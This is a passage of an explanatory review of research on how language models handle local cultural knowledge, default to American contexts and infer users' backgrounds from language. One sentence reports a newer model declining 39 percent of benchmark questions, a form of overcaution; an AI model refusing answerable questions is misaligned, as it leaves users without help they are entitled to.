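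Training on culturally grounded questions in many languages helps too. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports that *CulturalPangea*, a model for images and text trained this way, also improved in languages the questions didn't cover. The gains were largest in well-documented areas of culture, and highly local traditions remained difficult.

Models also predict many attitudes about equally well across regions. In *ChronoCulture* (2026), their accuracy on attitudes that had stayed stable was between 71 and 73 percent for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. Where attitudes had shifted strongly, models got both the earlier and the later period right in 35 percent of Western cases, but in only about 16 percent of cases in the Middle East, North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. *Accurate in space, unreliable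 in time* (2026), a study of values in 40 countries, makes the same contrast in its title. As new songs, exams and slang appear, what people have heard of can change much faster than their values, so these results are less reassuring about familiarity than the 71 to 73 percent accuracy alone would be.

### What a model can do with local knowledge

Local knowledge can improve a model's answer even if the model can't estimate how many people share that knowledge. A model with knowledge of Nigeria's university entrance exam can use it instead of the SAT to explain percentiles to the user in Lagos. The model still has to infer that she is in Nigeria, but without this knowledge it would have no local example to use.

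A model also needs some local knowledge to identify a term as culture-specific. For example, Igbo families in southern Nigeria attach a meaning to a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. A model that has never learned this cannot predict who would need it explained.

The most important skill here is estimating how many people in a place know something, and factual tests do not measure it. The hardest questions in *MSQA* concern little-known institutions and folklore that many local people would also get wrong, so a model could fail them and still judge accurately what its users know. The easier questions are more relevant because they cover common knowledge and regional customs. Representative models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions and 38.9 on the hard ones. Even with the higher score, a model could lack much of the knowledge its users take for granted. However, the question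 writers reconsidered questions that three earlier models answered too easily, so models probably know more about ordinary local matters than these scores suggest.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* reports that larger models also made better use of the local context they inferred. However, models still defaulted to the US when a message contained no cues.

### Gains depend on whose text the model learned from

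The gains are uneven. In the table, Doubao beats GPT-5.5 by 11 points in Chinese but trails it by 20 in Japanese and 28 in Korean. Chen and colleagues call this the locality effect, meaning that models do best on the cultures their training text probably covers well. They did not inspect the training text, so they infer its coverage from where models come from and how they score. Still, a difference in overall ability would not easily explain why Doubao leads in Chinese and trails in Korean.

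The locality effect supports the idea that models learn about a place from text that comes from it. It also suggests that they don't gain this knowledge automatically as they improve. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, scored higher than GPT-5.2 in English (54.8 against 51.0) but only about half as high in Japanese (16.4 against 30.1). A developer can raise a model's English score without teaching it much about Japan.

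Some differences between languages have less to do with knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 11.3 and 16.9. The newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, but it declined to answer 39 percent of all questions, compared with 18 percent for its predecessor, and the score penalises not answering.

The number of languages in a model's training is a particularly poor guide to its cultural knowledge. Tanwar and colleagues compared two models built for wide language coverage, Bloomz with 46 languages and Aya with 101, with models trained on far fewer. On four-option questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, Bloomz averaged 30 percent and Aya 32 percent. A Llama 2 model about the size of Bloomz scored 41 percent, and the newer Llama 3 scored 59 percent. Some models scored higher on questions about India,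 China and Japan than on those about Germany or Spain, so they did not simply favour the West.

In *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures and concluded that adding multilingual data does not reliably improve cultural understanding. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites research covering 194 languages in which multilingual training widened the geographical range of models' cultural knowledge but left it uneven.

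Whether model size narrows the differences between countries depends on the task. *CultureForest* (2026) tested models on everyday customs in 53 countries and regions. In one task, models chose the appropriate behaviour from four options. In a harder one, they judged every option separately, and in the hardest they wrote their own answer. The table shows three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The smallest has 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the middle one has 27 billion. "Difference" is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring country or region.

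| Task | Smallest: average | Smallest: difference | 27 billion: average | 27 billion: difference | Plus: average | Plus: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one option | 59 | 19 | 95 | 21 | 95 | 21 |
| Judge every option | 7 | 17 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 47 |
| Write an answer | 18 | 101 | 49 | 78 | 53 | 78 |

Written answers were scored from −100 to 100, so differences can exceed 100. On that task the larger models scored higher on average and more evenly, but a difference of 78 points is still very large. When the models judged every option, the smallest looked the most even because it failed almost everywhere. Going from 27 billion parameters to Plus, a stronger commercial model, barely changed the averages or the inequality.

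### Fluent Igbo and little knowledge of Igbo culture

A model can be much more fluent in a language than it is knowledgeable about the culture, as shown by tests on Igbo, a language of southern Nigeria with roughly 30 million speakers. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions from community sources about matters such as food, funerals and proverbs. They put each question to eight models in two forms, multiple choice with four options and open-ended.

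On a sample of 59 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right answer 87 percent of the time. When it had to explain the matter itself, only 2.3 percent of its answers were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, fell from 97 to 26 percent. Much of the knowledge that models appear to have in multiple-choice tests may therefore be an ability to recognise the most plausible option, and a chatbot has no list of options when it decides what to explain.

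Six of the eight models showed no statistically significant difference between their knowledge scores in English and Igbo. The models mostly lacked the knowledge in both languages, so better Igbo alone would not have helped. Among the four models in the middle of the ranking, neither size nor special training on African languages made a noticeable difference.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. Its knowledge score, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo. This fits the finding that local languages can give better access to local knowledge if the model has learned it and reads the language well enough. A single expert marked all the written answers, and most of the models were old by October 2026, when the study appeared. The results are a poor guide to how the best current models would do, but they show that a fluent answer in Igbo is weak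 evidence of local knowledge.

### Confident errors and missing sources

A model that lacks local knowledge often still sounds confident. Chen and colleagues asked models to report their confidence in their answers. When they reported more than 90 percent confidence, most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also badly overconfident, despite its high score.

This matters for explanations as well as for facts, because correctly deciding that a reader needs an explanation does little good if the explanation is wrong. A reader in Chicago who needs a Korean custom explained probably would not notice an error that someone in Seoul would.

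Web search helped only modestly. It raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and a smaller Doubao model by four to five points but did not improve those of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that search engines index many local sources poorly, and that models do not always connect what they find to the cultural setting of the question. The experiment covered few models and one search system, so better search might help more.

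The researchers also looked for English sources that directly answered the 913 non-English questions, and found them for only 43. The check was cautious and may have missed some, but the result is one of the better arguments for multilingual coverage. If most of this knowledge is hard to find in English, a model has to learn it from text in other languages.

### Values do not follow language ability reliably

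Studies of values give less support than studies of facts to the idea that better multilingual coverage removes cultural disparities. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked six models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine surveying random people about topics such as work, family and religion. They compared the share of imagined people who favoured each position with the results of large international surveys. They called a model US-centred in a language if its answers matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where that language is native.

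Five of the six models were US-centred in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The researchers chose Danish and Dutch partly because each is spoken mainly in one country. The language therefore gave the models a fairly clear clue about whose opinions to imagine, but their answers still often reflected American values.

Models with better language skills did not consistently match local opinion better. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma, those with better language skills matched it better in all four languages. Among three successive OpenAI models, those with better language skills matched it better in English but worse in Dutch, and there was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help only up to a point, after which other parts of training matter more.

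The study is good evidence against assuming that better Dutch brings Dutch values, but much weaker evidence that it never does. Three models per family, the latest from 2024, are too few to establish that. The models were also inconsistent and often gave different opinions when asked about the same topic again. A model's consistency was a stronger predictor than its language ability of how closely it matched real opinion, so noise may be hiding a trend.

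*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026) tested the effect of language more directly. In the study, four frontier models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. Repeating the questions for 16 societies in the local language of the original survey restored between 22 and 69 percent of the missing variation, depending on the model. In a further test with four societies, however, the added variation matched the real differences better in only two of the models. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

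A newer model was no better here. GPT-5 produced 49 percent of the real variation between societies and GPT-5.4 produced 43 percent, but the comparison is rough because the two ran with different reasoning settings.

The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, but most of that relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. Models may do badly on some poorer countries because those countries' norms differ most from the average, rather than because data about them is missing. The similar link with income in predictions of climate opinions could have the same kind of cause.

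### Models built for one region

Even models built for India answered questions about American culture more accurately than questions about Indian culture. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these models with six global ones and found the same pattern in all 12.

Developers had made several of the Indian models by training an existing global model further, and the researchers compared four of them with their starting points. None showed a substantial gain on questions about India. Accuracy fell from 57 to 45 percent in one case, from 57 to 52 percent in another and from 81 to 79 percent in a third, and it rose from 50 to 53 percent in the fourth. The changes of two or three points mean little because there were only 46 questions about India, and asking each one 120 times does not make the sample of Indian culture any larger.

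The Indian models' answers on values were no closer to Indian survey answers than the global models' were. In the survey data, 30 percent of Indian respondents said military rule would be a "very good" way to govern, and 17 percent said "very bad". One of the Indian models assigned a probability of 98 percent to "very bad".

Another part of the same study is more relevant to assumed familiarity. In it, 115 Indian participants wrote short texts on topics including their favourite festival and food, most with suggestions from either GPT-4o or an Indian model. Suggestions from both models introduced Westernised or exoticised writing. An exoticised description of Diwali resembles an over-explained one because both present the festival as unfamiliar to the reader. However, the study did not measure what readers already knew.

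Chinese models also lean towards American values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires on moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On one questionnaire, the Chinese models leaned towards American answers only about a tenth less than the American models did. Prompting in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced this lean slightly.

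The other questionnaire is less informative, because individual Chinese participants were no closer to the Chinese average than Americans were. But the general result contrasts with the factual tests, where several Chinese companies' models do especially well on questions about China. Doing better on factual questions about a country evidently does not make a model answer questionnaires as people there would, and it may not make the model write for them either.

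Regional training can work, at least for factual knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that models from China, France and the United Arab Emirates had a larger advantage in their home languages than other models did. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model, scored 13.1 on the French questions, while a general multilingual model of the same size scored 3.6. GPT-5.5, a larger general model, scored 66.5.

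The most likely explanation for the contrast with India is when the models first learn from local text. The models from China, France and the Emirates that Zhang and colleagues compared learned from multilingual text from the start, whereas several of the Indian models were built from global models that were already finished or nearly finished. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially for the first stage of training. The studies used different tests and models, so nobody has isolated the effect of timing. If this explanation is right, brief extra training in Hindi is a poor test of what a large amount of Indian writing could do.

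### When sharing knowledge erases local answers

Some ways of making a model more multilingual can also make it worse at questions whose answers vary by country. Developers often want a model that has learned a fact in English to give the same fact in Greek, so they may train it to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages. This helps with questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as how much of the human body is water. But when someone asks in Greek for the emergency number, the model should give the local number rather than the American 911.

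Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured both effects in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They tried four methods in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One trained the model on instructions and replies translated from English, two pushed it more directly to treat the languages alike, and the fourth shifted its internal activity towards English while it answered.

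Translated questions on academic subjects tested general knowledge. Questions about everyday life from a test called BLEnD tested local knowledge, with phrases such as "in Greece" removed, so the model had to infer the country from the language alone. On average, the four methods raised general accuracy by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but all of them lowered local accuracy. The method with the largest loss gained 1.9 points on general questions and lost 3.4 on local ones.

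These are modest changes in one model. BLEnD also has flaws: Uzor and colleagues note that it includes a question about what people in northern Nigeria eat at Thanksgiving, which they do not celebrate. Still, the losses appeared in all six languages, and after the training the model more often chose answers associated with the US or UK when the question was in another language. A developer who checked only the translated academic questions would have counted every method as an improvement.

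Part of the lost knowledge was still in the model. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Han and colleagues improved local answers by adding a fixed signal to the activity in one layer. This raised local accuracy from 46.9 to 48.1 percent in the model trained on translated instructions. Both kinds of answer improved when they pushed the model towards English in an earlier layer and towards local answers in a later one. But the models that had learned most strongly to treat languages alike recovered less, and Han and colleagues conclude that some of the loss is permanent.

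A wrong answer in Greek on this test could mean that the model has lost a fact about Greece or that it no longer treats Greek as a sign that the user means Greece. The partial recovery suggests that at least some of the errors are of the second kind. That would be a serious side effect for assumed familiarity, because a model could retain information about what Greeks know but become less likely to use it for someone who writes in Greek.

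## Which country a model assumes when the user does not say

When a message names no country, the model's default country acts as its starting guess about the user's background, P(*b* | message). If that guess is wrong, the model can misjudge what the user knows, even with accurate information about what people in each country have heard of. For example, a model that can supply the Greek emergency number may still give the American one to someone who writes in Greek if it assumes the wrong country.

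Suppose a woman in Toronto asks in English how to save for retirement, and the answer mentions the 401(k), an American retirement account, and the RRSP, its rough Canadian counterpart. Suppose also that the model has accurate figures for how many people know each term. In this invented example, 95 percent of Americans and 20 percent of Canadians know what a 401(k) is, while 5 percent of Americans and 90 percent of Canadians know what an RRSP is. With the threshold at 0.6, if the model had the information that she was Canadian, it would explain the 401(k) but not the RRSP.

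Now suppose the model assigns a 90 percent chance that she is American and a 10 percent chance that she is Canadian. Its estimate of the chance that she knows what a 401(k) is comes to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.875, so it leaves the term unexplained. For the RRSP, the estimate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.135, so it explains an account she may have held for years. The model makes both errors in one answer, even though all its figures for Americans and Canadians are correct.

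Researchers usually study which country a model assumes by asking it questions whose answers differ between countries and checking which country's answer it gives. This is a closer proxy for what the model assumes users know than a quiz about local history, because a guess about the user's country should affect both the facts and the explanations in an answer.

### Asking for the emergency number in twelve languages

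Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, built a test called LocQA from 44 questions that name no country. The questions cover facts such as the national emergency number, the start of the fiscal year and the shape of a stop sign. Sixteen annotators translated them into 12 languages and found 2,156 answers across 49 locales. Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The translations avoid words that would reveal the country. For example, the Hebrew question about parliament uses a general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would point to Israel.

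The researchers asked 32 models the bare questions, with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the newest. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each response and recorded which of the known answers the response gave as correct. It agreed with human reviewers on 92 percent of a sample of 80 judgements.

An American answer does not always show an American default. The legal drinking age in Indonesia is 21, as it is in the US, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may simply be right. The US-bias score allows for such coincidences. For each language,

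US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − average share of the language's locales where the US answer is correct

The first term is the observed share and the second is the expected share. The overall score is the average across the 11 languages other than English.

For the Spanish question about the emergency number, 911 is correct in the US and Mexico, which are both among the 20 Spanish locales, but Spain uses 112. If 911 were correct in 12 of the 20, a number chosen only for illustration, the expected share would be 0.6. A model that answers "911" would have an observed value of 1 and score 0.4 on this question, while a model that answers only "112" would score −0.6. A model that answered for one of the 20 countries at random would average zero over many tries.

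Across all models, American answers appeared in 50 percent of responses, compared with an expected 26 percent, so the average score was 0.24. Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.42, and Falcon 3, a fairly small open model, scored about zero. Mor-Lan and colleagues also sorted the American answers by their effect on the local ones.

| What the response did | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
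| Added the US answer beside a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model lists the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
| Preferred the US answer among several valid ones | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model answers "911" |
| Replaced the local answer with the US one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the US Constitution |

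In another 1.4 percent of responses, the model explained the local answer by comparing it with the American one. The remaining American answers happened to match the local ones, as with the Indonesian drinking age.

The bias varied widely by topic. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and the country, which include phone codes, currencies and constitutions, but only 0.07 for leisure and culture and 0.05 for law. The last two categories contain just a few questions each, so their scores are rough, but they are a reason not to treat 0.24 as a general measure of how American a model's assumptions are.

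### When a list counts as American

The largest group in the table is the weakest evidence of an American default. The Korean response about phone codes gets the maximum score of 1 for that question because it includes the American code, which neither North nor South Korea uses. But the question asked for "my" code without saying where the user was, and the response lists Korea first, so a reader in Seoul gets the number she needs. The response seems to reflect uncertainty about where she lives rather than an assumption that she lives in the US.

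The second group is ambiguous too. A model that answers "911" in Spanish may be defaulting to the US or Mexico, which has far more Spanish speakers than any other country. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models favour populous countries among those that share a language. Only the 6.5 percent of responses that replace a local answer with an American one are clear cases of the wrong default.

Listing several answers also raises the score, even when a model doesn't favour Americans. The expected share assumes that a model answers for one country at a time. Since the US counts as a Spanish locale, a model that listed every valid answer to a Spanish question would always include the American one. It would get the highest possible score in Spanish even though it treated all 20 countries equally.

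The scoring also cannot show that the US is the country models add most often, although Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that models consistently choose it as the point of comparison. The judge checked only for the American answer and the answers of countries that share the language, so in the Korean example it could not record that the model had also added Japan. To show that models add the US most often, the researchers would have to count additions from every country.

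Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, used a stricter method. They gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese about laws and public services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual annotator then labelled each of the 2,520 responses by the country whose rules it mainly described, or as a comparison of several countries or a general answer. The table shows the results for prompts with no added instructions.

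| Developer's country and prompt language | Mainly US | Mainly China | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US models, English | 29% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| US models, Chinese | 1% | 43% | 8% | 49% |
| Chinese models, English | 16% | 8% | 61% | 13% |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 1% | 62% | 19% | 18% |

Hardly any response to a Chinese prompt was mainly about American rules. The test covers different questions from LocQA and only one language besides English, so its figures are not directly comparable with LocQA's. But the contrast suggests that much of LocQA's 50 percent comes from counting every mention.

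A model that lists several countries' rules can still have a default country. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of responses in English described American rules, and the Chinese models chose them even more often than the American ones did. These single answers may be closer than the lists to what happens when a model assumes users know something. A model can list six countries' unemployment rules, but when it mentions the SAT, it must either explain the test or leave it unexplained. In English, it may make that choice as if the reader were American.

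### Ordinary questions in English

Short prompts about unemployment insurance can expose a default, but they don't show how often it affects ordinary users. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on questions that people had asked chatbots in English. It used a judge model to find responses that fell back on American laws, institutions or norms when the question didn't indicate a country.

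This happened in about 9 percent of responses without web search and 13 percent with it. Despite the overall rise, search significantly reduced the problem for Gemini and made no significant difference for the other two models. Many of the questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere. The rate for questions that depend on the country must therefore be higher than 9 percent, although the study does not give it.

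The American default in English extends to style. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that most models mainly write American English when asked to respond in English without a specified variety. Asking for British English moved them towards it but did not always remove the American forms. This shows that a default can partly persist after a direct request to change it, although spelling is weak evidence of what a model assumes a reader knows.

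A chatbot or search product may also have clues about the user's country that are not in the message. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) tested a search service that writes its answers with a language model. When the researchers kept the question's language fixed and changed only the internet connection's apparent location, the service named suppliers from a different country. Most of the other studies here gave models only the question, so they may overstate how often products get the country wrong.

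### Do larger models assume America more often?

Making models larger may not solve the problem. In LocQA, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones had higher US-bias scores. They suggest that models increasingly default to American views as they get better at retrieving cultural knowledge.

However, the score can rise with a model's accuracy even if its default stays the same. Suppose a model always answers for a randomly chosen local country, so it has no American leaning. Only 60 percent of its answers are correct, and its wrong answers never match the American one. The expected share is 26 percent, so the model gives the American answer in 0.6 × 26 = 15.6 percent of its responses and scores about −0.10. If it learns to answer every question correctly, its score rises by about ten percentage points to zero, even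 though it still chooses countries in the same way.

The results contain a sign of this problem. In the main test, the judge found neither a correct local answer nor the American one in 18.2 percent of responses, and this share ranged from 5 to 51 percent across models. Models that gave more recognisable answers tended to have higher US-bias scores, with a correlation of 0.80 (where 1 would be a perfect match). Mor-Lan and colleagues recalculated the main test scores using only responses with a recognisable answer, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. This supports the ranking, but the check did not cover the separate comparison of model sizes.

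A second finding seems to support the claim about size. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked the questions again with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", and looked at the remaining errors. American answers made up a larger share of the errors in more accurate models. The correlation was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those with more than 70 percent accuracy. They take this as evidence against the idea that larger models will naturally represent other cultures better.

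The finding concerns the share of errors, though, and users are affected by the total. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| Model | Errors | Share of errors that are American | American errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Stronger | 10 | 40% | 4 |

The stronger model's errors are twice as likely to be American, but it gives half as many American answers to people who have said they live elsewhere. The correlation supports the narrower claim that American errors disappear more slowly than other errors as models improve, but it doesn't show that larger models make more of them. The slower decline suggests that American errors have a separate cause.

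Other evidence on model size is thin and inconclusive. In Wang and Suresh's English prompts, averaged over all the instructions they tried, GPT-5.4 gave mainly American answers 25 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the four American models. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, did so 49 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 54 percent. The companies do not publish the sizes of the closed models, but GPT-5.4 is almost certainly much larger than the Llama model.

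### Models that can adapt once they know the country

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether models assume the wrong country because they lack information about other countries. The benchmark tests whether chatbots use what earlier conversations reveal about a user, and about 420 of its 1,936 questions depend on the user's location. In one, the user asks which of "our banks" has the best interest rates.

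Four models answered each question with no information about the user, then with a past conversation that hinted at the user's country, and then with the country stated. A judge model decided which country each answer suited best. The table shows how often that country was the user's own.

| Model | Nothing known | Past conversation with a hint | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8% | 73% | 99% |
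| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 11% | 83% | 100% |

The averages were 9.8 percent with no information and 99.7 percent with the country stated. The low figure partly reflects the test design. The users came from several countries and the questions did not indicate which, so a model that always assumed one country could be right only for the users who lived there. The judge could also label an answer as suiting all of the countries or none of them, so a careful general answer could count as a miss. However, Okite and colleagues report that most of the responses assumed a Western context, often an American one, and that few acknowledged the ambiguity or asked where the user was.

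The high figure is more informative because it shows that all four models could fit an answer to almost any country in the test once they knew which one to use. Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain most of their misses, which supports the rival view that models mainly misjudge who is asking. However, the judge checked which country an answer suited, but not whether its facts were right or what it explained. A model could recommend the right Indian banks and still leave an unfamiliar American financial term unexplained.

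Models sometimes assume their default country even when the user has hinted at another. One user had discussed the *Dictionary of Canadian Biography* and talked about volunteering for organisations "here". When this user asked for the best law school "in the country", the model suggested Harvard, Yale and Stanford, even though it had access to that conversation.

### What training as an assistant changes

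Mor-Lan and colleagues' other main claim is that instruction tuning increases models' bias toward the US. They compared about a dozen open base models with their instruction-tuned versions, giving both the same three examples to show the expected format. The examples had answers that are the same in every country, such as the sum of two and two. The tuned version had a higher US-bias score in every model family.

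Tuning also tended to even out how models treat countries that share a language. The researchers divided each country's share of a model's answers by its share of the answers in the dataset, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. Spain and Mexico have ratios above 1, and Honduras and El Salvador have ratios below 1. After tuning, the ratios generally moved closer to 1.

The researchers attribute both changes to tuned models listing more answers. The more a model's lists grew with tuning, the more its US-bias score rose, with a correlation of 0.95. The link with fairer treatment of other countries was weaker (0.47) and could easily be due to chance with so few models. Part of the 0.95 correlation may be built into the measurement, since adding an American answer lengthens the list and can also raise the score.

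Suppose a base model answers the Korean question about phone codes with "+82", while its tuned version lists the codes for Korea, the US and Japan. The base model scores 0 and the tuned one scores 1. Tuning has made the model less certain that the user is in South Korea, but no more certain that she is American. So the comparison shows that tuning makes models mention American facts more often, but not whether it makes them assume the user is American.

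The change could still affect what a model assumes users know. Mor-Lan and colleagues describe it as a shift from a local simulator to a global observer. A model that writes for the whole world would probably explain jollof rice even to a Nigerian. It might also leave the SAT unexplained if it overestimates how many people worldwide have heard of the exam. Nobody has tested whether models that give longer lists also give more unnecessary explanations, but both would follow from writing for no particular country.

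### When the favourite is Japan

Models do not always default to the United States, at least when they choose an example. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions about culture in each of 24 languages. They left the country blank in the questions, as in "What values shape family life in region/place?", and told the models to choose the place.

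On average, 66 percent of answers named a country where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, models named Japan most often, an average of 577 times per 10,560 answers in languages that are not official there. The US averaged 414 by the same measure, or about 4 percent of answers, which is another sign that models default to the US much less outside English when they have to choose. In English, Japan received 2,893 mentions and the US 2,028. The pattern varied by topic, with the US ahead on geography and the economy.

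The researchers then compared eight open base models with their tuned versions, using only English. Mentions of Japan rose in every pair, from an average of 148 to 341. Mentions of the US rose from 299 to 343 on average but fell in four pairs, including all three sizes of Qwen2.5.

Even the average rise in mentions of the US is doubtful, because the tuned models gave more usable answers and so had more chances to mention any country. On average, the base models failed to give a usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the tuned models. After tuning, mentions per 100 usable answers rose from about 14 to 26 for Japan but fell from about 28 to 26 for the US.

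OLMo's developers publish versions of the models from several stages of training, which show roughly when the preference appears. The models first learn to predict text, then learn from examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then go through further training. The table gives the number of mentions in the 1,320 English questions at each stage.

| Model | Japan: base | Japan: after fine-tuning | Japan: final | US: base | US: after fine-tuning | US: final |
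|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |

Most of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which shifted one model towards the US and another towards Japan. Part of the increase for OLMo 3 arose because its base version gave no usable answer to 608 of the questions. The base models also needed a different prompt with worked examples. When the researchers gave the final versions of these three models the same prompt, the leaning towards Japan and the US largely remained, so the prompt alone is unlikely to explain it.

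These results are only loosely connected to what a model assumes its user knows. The study measures only which country a model tends to write about, and that can differ from the country it writes for. An English answer about Japanese family life, for example, may well explain every Japanese word because the model assumes the reader is foreign.

This study's finding about timing carries over. The argument for coverage relies mostly on the text that a base model learns from, but the strongest preferences between countries in this study appeared later, when the models were fine-tuned on a much smaller set of example responses. If the guess about the user's country also forms during fine-tuning, a developer could add a great deal of Nigerian writing to the base model's training text and then lose much of the benefit by fine-tuning on examples written for Americans. Testing this would require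 comparing the same stages, but with questions that reveal whom the model is writing for.

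## How much the language of a message reveals about its writer

The third premise of the argument for coverage is that the language of a message shows whose knowledge the model should assume. For some languages this is nearly true, since most people who write in Japanese grew up in Japan. But many people outside the US write to chatbots in English, one language can serve dozens of countries, and people move. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a guess on new evidence, shows how these facts limit what a model can infer:

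P(*b* | language) = P(language | *b*) × P(*b*) / P(language)

The chance that someone writing in a given language has a particular background depends on how often people with that background write in the language, how common the background is among users, and how common the language is. None of these depends on how well a model handles the language, so better training can help the model learn the true chance but can't change it. For example, if 30 percent of the people who write in English are American and no other country has a larger share, a model that guesses the country from the language alone will be right at most 30 percent of the time, even if its English is perfect.

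### Who writes to chatbots in English

More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Most users who mainly write in English probably live outside the US. Americans send 330 million of the 2.5 billion daily messages, or 13 percent, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's page that repeats a figure from OpenAI. If English writers are 40 to 50 percent of users and nearly all Americans write in English, Americans are about 26 to 33 percent of English writers.

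This estimate is rough because it mixes counts of users with counts of messages. Still, Americans would have to be at least 20 to 25 percent of all users to make up half of the English writers. The same figures imply that 31 to 43 percent of users outside the US write mainly in English. Better coverage of Hindi or Yoruba would not help a model work out where these users come from.

Many of them are in India. In February, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil, about 203,000 conversations. The table shows how often people used their country's main chat language when they wanted a task done and when they mostly shared feelings or reflections. The rate for information requests fell in between.

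| Country | Language counted | Conversations about a task | Expressive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | English | 96% | 85% |
| India | English | 89% | 69% |
| Pakistan | English | 87% | 74% |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 85% | 76% |

The participants were online micro-workers, and most knew English well, so the figures for whole countries are probably lower. But if even half of India's weekly users wrote mainly in English, that would be 50 million people.

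The difference between the two columns mostly reflects what people talked about. Within a single topic, such as health, people usually used English about as often in expressive conversations as in others. Casual greetings in Nigeria were an exception, with English at 51 percent in expressive conversations and 90 percent in the rest. Part of that gap may be an error, because language-detection software does badly on short messages.

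A model also cannot assume that people in an English-speaking country will write in English. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that only 61 percent of the Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, were in English. WildChat's users chose an unusual research interface, so those in Australia may not be typical Australians. The figure also doesn't measure what share of all messages in Chinese, for example, come from Australia, which a model would need to know to judge where someone writing in Chinese lives.

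### Why people choose a language

People also choose languages for reasons that have little to do with their background. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 95 percent of chatbot users said they used Italian and 52 percent said they also used English. Many preferred English for work and Italian for personal matters, and some expected more reliable answers in English. A few wrote in English to practise it. When one of these people switches to English, the model loses a strong clue that she is Italian, although her knowledge has not changed.

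The chatbot can also influence which language people write in. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied students in Curaçao and Aruba, where people use four languages in daily life. The chatbot opened in English, and the students mostly used English even though the researchers had told them they could reply in any language. The researchers conclude that the students' language switching with the chatbot did not reflect their everyday multilingualism. The study did not vary the opening language, so it cannot show how much the greeting mattered.

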